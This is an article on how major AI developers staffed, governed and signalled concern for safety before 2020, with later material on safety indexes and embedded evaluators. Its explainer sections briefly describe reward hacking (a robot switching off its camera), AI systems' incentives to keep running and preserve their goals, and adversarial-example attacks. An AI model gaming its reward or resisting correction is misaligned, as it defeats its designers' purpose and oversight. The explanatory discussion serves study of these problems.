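# Safety Teams, Governance and Safety Research at Major AI Developers Before 2020

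## The companies and what "safety" meant before 2020

Between 2014 and 2019, the companies that led research in artificial intelligence (AI) began hiring researchers to work on the safety of their own systems. They also published papers, set up boards, and wrote principles and charters. People still disagree about how much of this work there was and how seriously the companies took it, partly because researchers used the word "safety" for quite different things.

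### The developers

Two of the organisations had the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the older of the two, in September 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for £400 million, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, a wiki chronology built mostly from press reports. The founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

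OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Fortune (2015) reported that it had $1 billion from backers including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud division, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In the launch statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly" (quoted in The Next Web).

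Google had a second research group, Google Brain, which it started in-house in 2011 and kept separate from DeepMind until 2023. The two groups had the same owner, so a count by company treats them as one.

The other developers were much larger businesses that wanted AI mainly for their existing products and services. Microsoft had software, cloud computing and a long-established research division. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in late 2013 and had reportedly tried to buy DeepMind. IBM marketed its Watson systems to business customers, and Amazon had a cloud business and the Alexa voice assistant. In China, Baidu ran the leading search engine, Tencent ran the messaging service WeChat, and Alibaba ran the largest online marketplaces. All three built AI laboratories during the 2010s.

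### How AI risk became a company matter

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if machines came to exceed people at nearly everything. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out two claims that much of the argument depends on. The first is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, so a very capable system would not drop a goal because the goal was foolish. The second is that a system with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, since all of these help it achieve the goal. If both claims hold, a designer who gets the goal slightly wrong may not be able to correct it.

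Everitt and colleagues also recorded objections. The researcher Eric Drexler held that very capable AI need not be a planner with long-term goals and could remain a collection of specialised tools. Bostrom worried about that proposal because commercial competitors would find more general tools hard to resist, since the more general a tool is, the more work its owner can hand over to it.

In a November 2014 online comment preserved in the DeepMind chronology, Musk wrote that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He added that the leading AI companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety", but that it remained to be seen whether those steps would work.

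In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on research priorities for AI. About 8,600 people had signed the letter by the time *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) cited it. The attached research agenda covered legal and economic questions as well as the control of advanced systems, without firmly separating them.

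AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Its success made the pace of AI progress visible to people who did not read research papers. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a joint body to discuss good practice. In January 2017 researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

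DeepMind's founders asked for their ethics board months before Bostrom's book came out, so it isn't clear that these events caused the companies to act. Nor did the events persuade everyone. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, dismissed the concern in 2017, the year of Asilomar.

### Machine learning and reward

In machine learning, engineers build a model with many adjustable numbers instead of writing out the rules for a task. A training procedure then changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a good score.

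Reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used for AlphaGo, uses a score to train a program called the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and sends back an action. The environment also returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In Go, the reward is easy to define because the rules determine who has won. Most useful work has no built-in score, so somebody has to write a formula to calculate the reward, called the reward function.

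Amodei and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can earn that reward by switching off its camera. They called this reward hacking, where a system satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. If another robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the formula doesn't account for vases. The problem has persisted. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of reward hacking, lists a decade of later work on it, including a test in which AI coding agents can succeed only by breaking a rule.

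### Three kinds of work

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend and avoid harmful accidents, including in systems more capable than today's. The definition draws heavily on Amodei and colleagues, who sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. The designer may know the right objective, but it takes too much time or effort to check often, so the system has to extrapolate between checks. Even with the right objective, the system may do damage by trying something dangerous while it learns or by meeting conditions unlike those of its training.

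OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credits Google Brain researchers with leading the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which also had co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. Dario Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by the end of August, when the Future of Life Institute (2016) published an interview about the paper. Both companies can fairly claim the work, so adding together their lists of safety papers could count it twice.

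AI ethics and fairness work deals with the harms of AI already in use, including bias, loss of privacy and lack of accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that safety and ethics researchers also explain failures differently. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to existing inequalities that the system absorbs and spreads.

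Capability research is research meant to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. AlphaGo belongs here.

These definitions go by what the researchers were trying to do. Outsiders mostly see papers, and some papers fit more than one definition.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In a well-known case, an attacker changes the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly, and the model classifies it as a gibbon with high confidence. The attacker finds the change by computing which small shift in the pixels most raises the score of a wrong answer.

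OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety", and DeepMind researchers included adversaries in a list of safety problems the same year. Amodei and colleagues had earlier treated attacks as part of security, a neighbouring subject, which makes sense if safety is about accidents. The boundary is still unsettled. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm, while a 2021 roadmap that Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt helped write lists robustness as one of the four problems of machine-learning safety.

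Some researchers also doubted whether the work protected anyone. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google Brain, examined the many papers on defending models against tiny alterations and found no real case in which an attacker needed the alteration to be invisible. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can crop the picture to evade detection, and viewers will not mind. Many of the defences also raised the model's error rate on unaltered inputs, which helped an attacker who simply submits such inputs until the model gets one wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the OpenAI post, added a note that research on tiny alterations could still be useful basic science.

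### Bias in word representations

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The difference between the numbers for "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that "computer programmer" and "homemaker" differ in about the same way in an embedding trained on Google News. A search engine that used this embedding could rank John's page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

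The team, from Boston University and Microsoft Research, used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in the embedding that represents gender. They then removed that direction from words that have no gender by definition, such as "nurse", but kept it in words that do, such as "queen". If *g* is a vector of length one in that direction and *w* is the vector for "nurse", the corrected vector is *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, rescaled to the original length of *w*.

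This is fairness research, and Amodei and colleagues listed fairness among the neighbouring problems. But their phrase "unintended and harmful behavior" describes the stereotypes rather well, since nobody meant the embedding to carry them and they can do harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, including this work. They think many safety researchers would probably agree if asked, yet the field often treats work on bias and privacy as marginal.

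### Learning from human feedback

For some tasks nobody can write the reward function, but people know a good attempt when they see one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, had people watch pairs of clips of an agent at work, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict reward from those choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are its predicted totals for the two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

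*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

If two clips had equal total predicted reward, each had a 50% predicted chance of being preferred by a person, and a one-point lead raised a clip's chance to about 73%. The agent then trained on the predicted reward using standard reinforcement learning. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) presented its method as a way to ease the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values, and to extend reinforcement learning to tasks it could not yet handle. The method served both aims. It later helped turn language models into commercial assistants, and some safety researchers now blame it for speeding up the AI race. Its defenders answer that somebody would soon have developed it anyway, and that researchers needed a basic solution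 before they could work on harder problems. If research is classified by its aims, this work was both safety and capability research.

### How the total moves with the definition

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurement. They ranked dozens of models by general ability and by performance on tests that developers present as safety tests, then computed how closely the two rankings agreed. They treated a correlation below 40% as low.

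| Area | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Adversarial robustness | Naturally confusing photographs | 98% |
| | Computed pixel changes | −42% |

On these figures, the kind of progress that human feedback brings is hard to distinguish from capability, while bias, which many safety researchers leave out, is easier to separate. The result needs some caution when applied to the period before 2020, because the language models all came later and a correlation across models cannot show how a particular technique affects a particular model.

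Counts of papers depend just as much on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtering first by keyword and then with a language model. They found 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety papers alone make up 2.8% of the total, and adding the mixed and ethics papers raises the share to 6.3%. Those years fall after the period covered here, but anyone counting papers from 2014 to 2019 would also have to decide whether to include ethics.

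Under a strict enough definition of safety, almost no research from before 2020 counts. Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (June 2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed AI as a threat to humanity's existence at any length. So a critic who says the companies did next to no safety research before 2020 and a company that points to hundreds of papers may both be accurate. Headcounts of fairness staff at Microsoft and technical safety staff at OpenAI also measure different things, so it is misleading to add or compare them as "safety" staff.

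Keeping the kinds of work separate makes it possible to answer, at least partly, three questions about the period. What people, papers, committees and legal commitments did each company have? Which of these are credible signs of concern, given that some required very little of a company? How did the effort compare with what the same companies were spending to make AI more capable?

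## What makes a sign of concern for safety credible

Outsiders cannot observe directly how much a company cares about safety. They observe indicators, such as a safety team, a paper, an ethics board or a cancelled product, and use them to judge the company's safety attention: the staff, money and decision-making power it gives to preventing harm from its AI. That judgement rests on three premises:

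1. A company that was concerned about safety would probably do this.
2. A company that was not concerned probably would not.
3. Outsiders can check that the company did it.

Published ethical principles are hardly any evidence that a company is responsible if most irresponsible companies would publish them too. It is easy to miss this by considering only whether a responsible company would publish them.

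### How far an indicator should move an observer

A single number, the likelihood ratio, captures how well an act separates concerned companies from unconcerned ones:

likelihood ratio = P(act, if concerned) / P(act, if unconcerned)

An observer starts with some odds that a company is concerned about safety. After seeing the company do something, the observer multiplies those odds by the probability that a concerned company would do it, divided by the probability that an unconcerned company would. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change.

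Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is as likely to be concerned about safety as not. The company might publish a list of AI principles, or it might give an outside group a veto over its product launches. The percentages in the first two rows below are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| | Publishing principles | Giving outsiders a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned companies that would do it | 95% | 20% |
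| Unconcerned companies that would do it | 80% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 20 |
| Chance the company is concerned, if it does it | 54% | 95% |
| Chance the company is concerned, if it does not | 20% | 45% |

Publishing principles raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 54%, while giving outsiders a veto raises it to 95%. The lack of a veto means little, because few companies, concerned or not, would grant one. But nearly every concerned company would publish principles, so not publishing them is a bad sign. An easy step like this is therefore stronger evidence when it is missing than when it is present.

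The 95% estimate holds only if outsiders can tell a real veto from a fake one. Suppose another 9% of unconcerned companies would announce a veto they could secretly override. Then 10% of unconcerned companies would appear to have a veto, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2, and the observer's estimate would drop to 67%.

Collecting many easily produced indicators doesn't help much either, because they can share a cause. Ten independent indicators, each as weak as the principles, would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.6, which is useful evidence. But a communications department can produce principles, a website, a conference panel and several memberships in one month, all for the same reason. If the company would have done either all ten or none, together they are no stronger evidence than one.

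The ratio helps show where people disagree, even though nobody knows the real percentages and concern comes in degrees. Admirers and critics of Google's 2018 AI principles would probably agree that a concerned company publishes principles. They disagree about how many unconcerned companies would do the same.

### Costly signals

Employers have a similar problem. They can't tell before hiring which applicants are productive, and every applicant has a reason to say they are. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could solve this even if it taught people nothing useful.

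In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, whatever their education. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2, in money and effort combined. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

If the employer asks for *y*\* units of education, a less productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − *y*\*, compared with 1 without it, so will not get it if *y*\* is more than 1. A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 as long as *y*\* is less than 2. If the employer asks for 1.5 units, getting the education would leave the less productive worker with 0.5 and the more productive one with 1.25, so only the more productive workers get it and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If the employer asks for half a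 unit, everybody gets it, and if the employer asks for three, nobody does, so in either case the employer learns nothing about who is more productive.

Spence's "critical assumption" is that a signal takes less money or effort to acquire for people who have the quality it is meant to show, so expense alone doesn't make a signal credible. If education took the same money and effort for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about it.

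A costly signal here means an act that a company without real concern for safety would lose too much by imitating. A safety laboratory with a budget of $10 million costs a rich company the same amount whatever its motives, so an unconcerned company will also fund one if the good publicity is worth more than that. Giving outsiders a veto over product launches is a more credible signal, because a company that plans to launch products the outsiders would block gives up far more than a company with no such plans.

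The comparison with hiring is imperfect, partly because Spence's employer eventually learns how productive the new workers are and revises any mistaken beliefs about education. In 2017, nobody could find out whether a company's safety work would be good enough for AGI, because AGI did not exist, so mistaken beliefs about which signs mattered could last a long time.

Spence also chose to study people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. But Google and Microsoft deal with regulators, customers and recruits every year, and a company known for breaking its word may suffer for it later. This makes even an easily made promise somewhat credible, provided somebody notices when the company breaks it.

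### Four tests

Four tests follow from this, and they apply to a safety team or a published paper as much as to a charter.

- Cost: how much more would this have cost a company that didn't care? The cost may be money, but it may also be delay, lost customers or lost control.
- Verifiability: could outsiders confirm that the company did it, and that it worked as described? Anyone can read a published paper. A secret ethics board fails this test even if it is powerful.
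- Power to bind: who could stop the company from going back on it? An act is evidence about the people in charge at the time, and companies change their leaders, their owners and their minds. A blog post binds nobody, while a contract that a court would enforce can bind the next chief executive too.
- Persistence: did it last once it got in the way of making money or keeping up with competitors? This is often the most telling test, but it takes years. The outside council that Google announced and dissolved in the spring of 2019 didn't last long enough to take it.

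An act can pass one test and fail another. OpenAI gave up very little by making its 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but keeping it would require an enormous sacrifice. It can also be hard for outsiders to judge how much a developer is sacrificing. OpenAI publicly held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for much of 2019, and people argued about whether this was a sacrifice or good publicity.

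### Ethics washing

By 2018 some critics thought companies were engaged in ethics washing, which means using ethical statements or bodies to improve a company's image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that governments and companies were treating ethics as an easy alternative to law. He credits the title phrase to a talk by Chris Marsden that May. At one conference, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. Yet DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for it.

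This claim is stronger than saying that unconcerned companies publish principles as readily as concerned ones, which would make the likelihood ratio 1. If principles help keep regulators away, the companies with the most to fear from regulation have the most reason to publish them. The ratio could then fall below 1, and publishing principles would count slightly against a company.

Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. The people affected should take part early and regularly, and an independent outside body should be able to oversee the work. The organisation should explain how it reaches its decisions and justify its choice of values. It should not let ethics replace legal rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. These conditions address well whether commitments can be verified, and to some extent whether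 they are binding. None of them concerns what the organisation gives up, though, and a company could meet all six with commitments that never restrict what it wants to do.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, which spent nine months writing the ethics guidelines that the Commission published in April 2019. In an op-ed that month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the talk of "trustworthy AI" as a way to develop future markets and ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his wider accusation that technology firms were funding academic ethics research to create an illusion of action.

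Metzinger had wanted more from the guidelines than the group agreed to, so his account comes from someone who lost the argument. Haggstrom (2019) shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but he too had a stake, having worked with Metzinger on text left out of the final version. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. Both of his opinions can be right, because industry could have weakened the guidelines and still left them better than any others available.

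Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was increasing but thought that critics reacting against it had wrongly begun to reduce ethics to ethics boards and self-regulation, and to dismiss all of it as a cover-up. Bietti saw moral philosophy as a way of comparing policies, which can be used to criticise a company's ethics board as easily as to defend it. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics, which is a reason to judge each company separately.

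Statements that are easy to make also have a practical use, because once a company has published a promise, employees can quote it in a protest and journalists can compare it with what the company does. For example, several companies promised to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger levels. Because those promises were public, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could point out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped them.

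The same example shows how little this can achieve. The promises made the retreat visible, but all four companies retreated anyway.

### Claims that others can check

Some of the people working on this problem before 2020 worked at OpenAI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, even if all of them would be better off spending more. A company is more willing to spend more on safety if it trusts its competitors to do the same, and trust is easier when each can see what the others are doing.

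*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., April 2020) argued that developers should make claims specific enough for others to test. It listed ways to support such claims, including outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, a shared record of incidents and precise measurement of computing power.

A company's claim about safety is more credible if it can be checked. An example would be "A tenth of our researchers worked full-time on safety last year, and an auditor has seen the payroll," whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. A company could have made a checkable claim like this in 2016 without any new technology.

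### Counting public statements

Most people who wanted to compare AI developers before 2020 had only public statements to go on. The most thorough attempt was *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), which aimed to cover every project in the world working towards AGI. Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, searched 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's main journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. The search turned up 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were not active on safety, and corporate projects were more likely to be active than academic ones.

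Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise and also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They sorted projects into four categories. Active projects had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, moderate ones acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and dismissive ones argued that the concern was misguided. The fourth category was for projects with too little available information to classify. They also applied the new categories to the 2017 projects.

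| Projects | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first identified | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, with projects found later | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

A quarter of the 2020 projects were active on safety. For 2017, the share drops from 29% to 23% when the projects found later are included. This drop comes from a more thorough search that found more small projects, not from any company becoming less careful. A change of a few percentage points in figures like these may therefore reflect the search more than the companies' behavior.

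The gap between companies and universities is also smaller than it sounds. Fitzgerald and colleagues found active or moderate engagement with safety at 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) and 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%), so one more engaged academic project would have closed the gap.

Being classed as active on safety could also mean very little. AGI Laboratory, a small company, counted as active because its ethics web page gave extensive attention to AGI safety. This was the highest category available, even to a company with dozens of safety researchers. It also included projects that did some safety work while calling other people's safety concerns misguided.

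The survey also left out most of the era's machine learning projects. There were too many to examine individually, so it included them only if they explicitly aimed at AGI. It classed Google Brain as working on narrower AI and so excluded it, even though Google Brain researchers had led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Fitzgerald and colleagues treated their count of 72 projects as a minimum because they had searched mainly in English and some projects were probably secret. They also warned that a project might do safety work without publishing it, or might "recklessly pursue self-interested goals" behind a responsible public image. Their figures on profit support this caution, since only three of the 45 projects based at least partly in for-profit companies said that profit was one of their goals. If public statements are such a poor guide to whether companies want to make money, they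 may not be a much better guide to whether companies care about safety.

### Checking from outside

By 2026 observers had two further kinds of evidence: graded comparisons of companies and evaluators working inside them.

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024 and two more editions in 2025. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

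This improves on counting statements because the experts judged the quality of each company's policies and compared them with its behaviour. They concluded that leaders' reassuring words at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

The index still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Its evidence came from published material and a questionnaire, which four of the nine companies did not answer, including all three that received failing grades. Those three may have ignored the questionnaire because they are careless about safety, or they may have scored lower because the experts had less evidence to credit. The Future of Life Institute counts ten of the 37 indicators as concerning information sharing, so companies also earn marks for openness itself.

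The choice of judges also matters because several are prominent advocates of stronger action against AI risk, as Axios noted. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt, because much of the safety work then falls to the customer.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, get much closer to the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the company may already have used it internally for a long time, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests AI models and hopes to do this work itself, wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims. This is close to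 what Brundage and colleagues asked for in 2020.

In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its results. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

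This is much easier to verify than anything Baum could use in 2017. The company also takes a risk, because the evaluators may find and publish things it would rather keep quiet, and a company unconcerned about safety would presumably have more of them.

The weakness of embedded evaluation is that the evaluators can't bind the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting its acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority seems right, because METR can tell the public what it finds, within the limits on publication, but can't stop Anthropic from doing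 anything.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but argued that the access fell short of Altman's promise. This comparison was possible only because Altman had made the promise in public. At the start of December 2026, both companies' arrangements were only weeks old, and no one could yet know whether they would survive a very damaging report.

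## Technical safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain

A technical safety team is a group whose main task is technical safety research, with its own leader and research agenda. By this definition, DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams by 2017, and Google Brain probably never had one before 2020. The definition excludes ethics and policy staff, whom DeepMind also treats separately in *We want AI to benefit the world*.

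### How the teams started

DeepMind's team became publicly known in November 2016, when Business Insider's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016) reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined it. The report relied partly on LinkedIn and the researchers' websites. Business Insider could not say when the group had started, and DeepMind did not immediately comment.

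Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Leike, who was also an associate of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, said he studied problems "orthogonal to capability", such as how to give an agent a good objective. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote papers with the group, which connected it directly to the company's leadership. By about the end of 2018, DeepMind had at least two safety groups, one for AGI safety and one for verifying neural networks and making them robust to adversarial examples.

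OpenAI's team began with Dario Amodei, who arrived in about July 2016. Paul Christiano, a former intern, joined full-time, as Tang, Clark and Brockman announced in *Team update*. A year after Amodei arrived, the two were still the whole team, he said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. A third researcher was due to start within weeks.

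In November 2017, TWIML's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* listed Amodei as "Team Lead for Safety Research". He still led the team in January 2018, when Daniel Ziegler, a software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning, asked him how to get a job in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, Ziegler spent about six weeks studying reinforcement learning full-time on Amodei's advice, and OpenAI hired him.

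Ziegler described OpenAI's safety team to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*. Most of OpenAI was trying to advance AI, and some teams put everyone on one large project, such as a program that played the video game Dota 2. The safety team ran several small projects, each with one or two researchers, and tried to use advances made elsewhere in the company. It focused mainly on giving AI systems the right objective, mostly by collecting human feedback, and somewhat less on making systems pursue that objective reliably.

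The team then divided. Geoffrey Irving managed the alignment researchers until he left OpenAI and Christiano took over. Chris Olah came from Google Brain in late 2018 to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. By May 2020, when Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, OpenAI had four safety teams. Reflection, under Christiano, worked on learning from human feedback. Clarity worked on interpretability. Another team worked on safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage. Foresight, which included Hernandez, measured and tried to predict AI progress.

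Google Brain, which lost both Amodei and Olah to OpenAI, is harder to classify. Catherine Olsson, who moved from OpenAI to Brain, told Wiblin and Harris that she worked in Ian Goodfellow's team on adversarial machine learning. That team studied attacks on models, but also generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to fool another. Research on these networks is mostly a way of making models better, so although Goodfellow's team had a leader and an agenda, safety was only part of its work. Olsson added that Brain, unlike DeepMind and OpenAI, did not focus on AGI.

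Brain and the other industry laboratories also employed researchers who were not on a safety team but chose topics such as robustness because they worried about advanced AI. A count of safety team members omits them, and adding everyone who worked on robustness would not fix this, because many of those researchers did not share that worry.

### Counting the researchers

Sebastian Farquhar estimated the teams' sizes in February 2017, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He used full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two people working half-time count as one. His figures come first in this table, which also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on AI safety longer than any of the companies.

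| Date | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | DeepMind, technical safety | 3–4 FTEs |
| End of 2016 | OpenAI and Google Brain, technical safety | 0.5–1.5 FTEs each |
| End of 2016 | MIRI, research fellows | 7 |
| July 2017 | OpenAI's safety team, in a staff of about 55 | 2 |
| September 2018 | Whole field, focused on safety | 37, plus MIRI's researchers |
| September 2018 | Whole field, part-time | 38 |
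| 2022 | Whole field, technical work on existential risk | about 300 |

Farquhar estimated that the three company groups together had between four and seven FTEs, at most as many as MIRI. But his figures are rough. He asked some of the researchers, and others outside the companies, how much of their time went to safety. He based his number for DeepMind on anecdotes about hiring that DeepMind had not confirmed. He also counted only people who explicitly thought of their work as AI safety, which would exclude someone at Google Brain who studied the same problems for another reason.

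Most of DeepMind's recruits arrived right at the end of 2016, so the year-end headcount includes people who had worked there for only a few weeks. Several of the companies' new researchers also came from nonprofits and universities. Hiring them is evidence that the companies wanted safety researchers, but it didn't increase the number of safety researchers in the world.

OpenAI's figure for July 2017 is also uncertain, although it came from the team's leader, Amodei. He first gave a figure of two people, but later in the same interview he told Wiblin that three or four were doing technical safety work. He may have been including the new recruit and a colleague from another team. Two people would be just under 4% of the 55 staff, and four would be just over 7%.

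The September 2018 count was informal, and its total depends on how part-time researchers are counted. The field had 56 FTEs outside MIRI if each part-time researcher counts as half a person, and 37 if they are excluded. The 2022 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, which estimated the number of people working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. The field clearly grew a great deal between the two dates, but the estimates use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would give a misleadingly exact growth rate.

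Good figures for team sizes at the end of 2019 are missing. The nearest evidence for OpenAI is from 2020, when Reflection had seven members and Foresight had at least four. If the remaining two teams were about as large, OpenAI had roughly twenty people on its safety teams. This is a guess, and at least a fifth of that total comes from Foresight, whose work may not count as safety research. In 2022, about 100 OpenAI researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

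DeepMind's safety headcount is even harder to guess. Years later, its own safety researchers thought any number from 30 to 50 was a defensible size for their teams, depending on whom they counted.

Outsiders have tried to compile better information from public records. Rice runs AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, which lists hundreds of people who have worked at OpenAI. In its 2023 version, 7,841 of the 7,982 positions had no subject recorded, and only 50 were labelled "technical research". What people work on is usually harder to find online than their names and employers.

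### Safety and scaling under one leader

Amodei is the hardest person to place in any of these counts because he was the first leader of OpenAI's safety team and later became a leader of the work that made its models much more capable. When he left at the end of 2020, he was vice president of research. In announcing his departure, OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever.

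OpenAI's work on scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback all began as safety projects, according to *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025).

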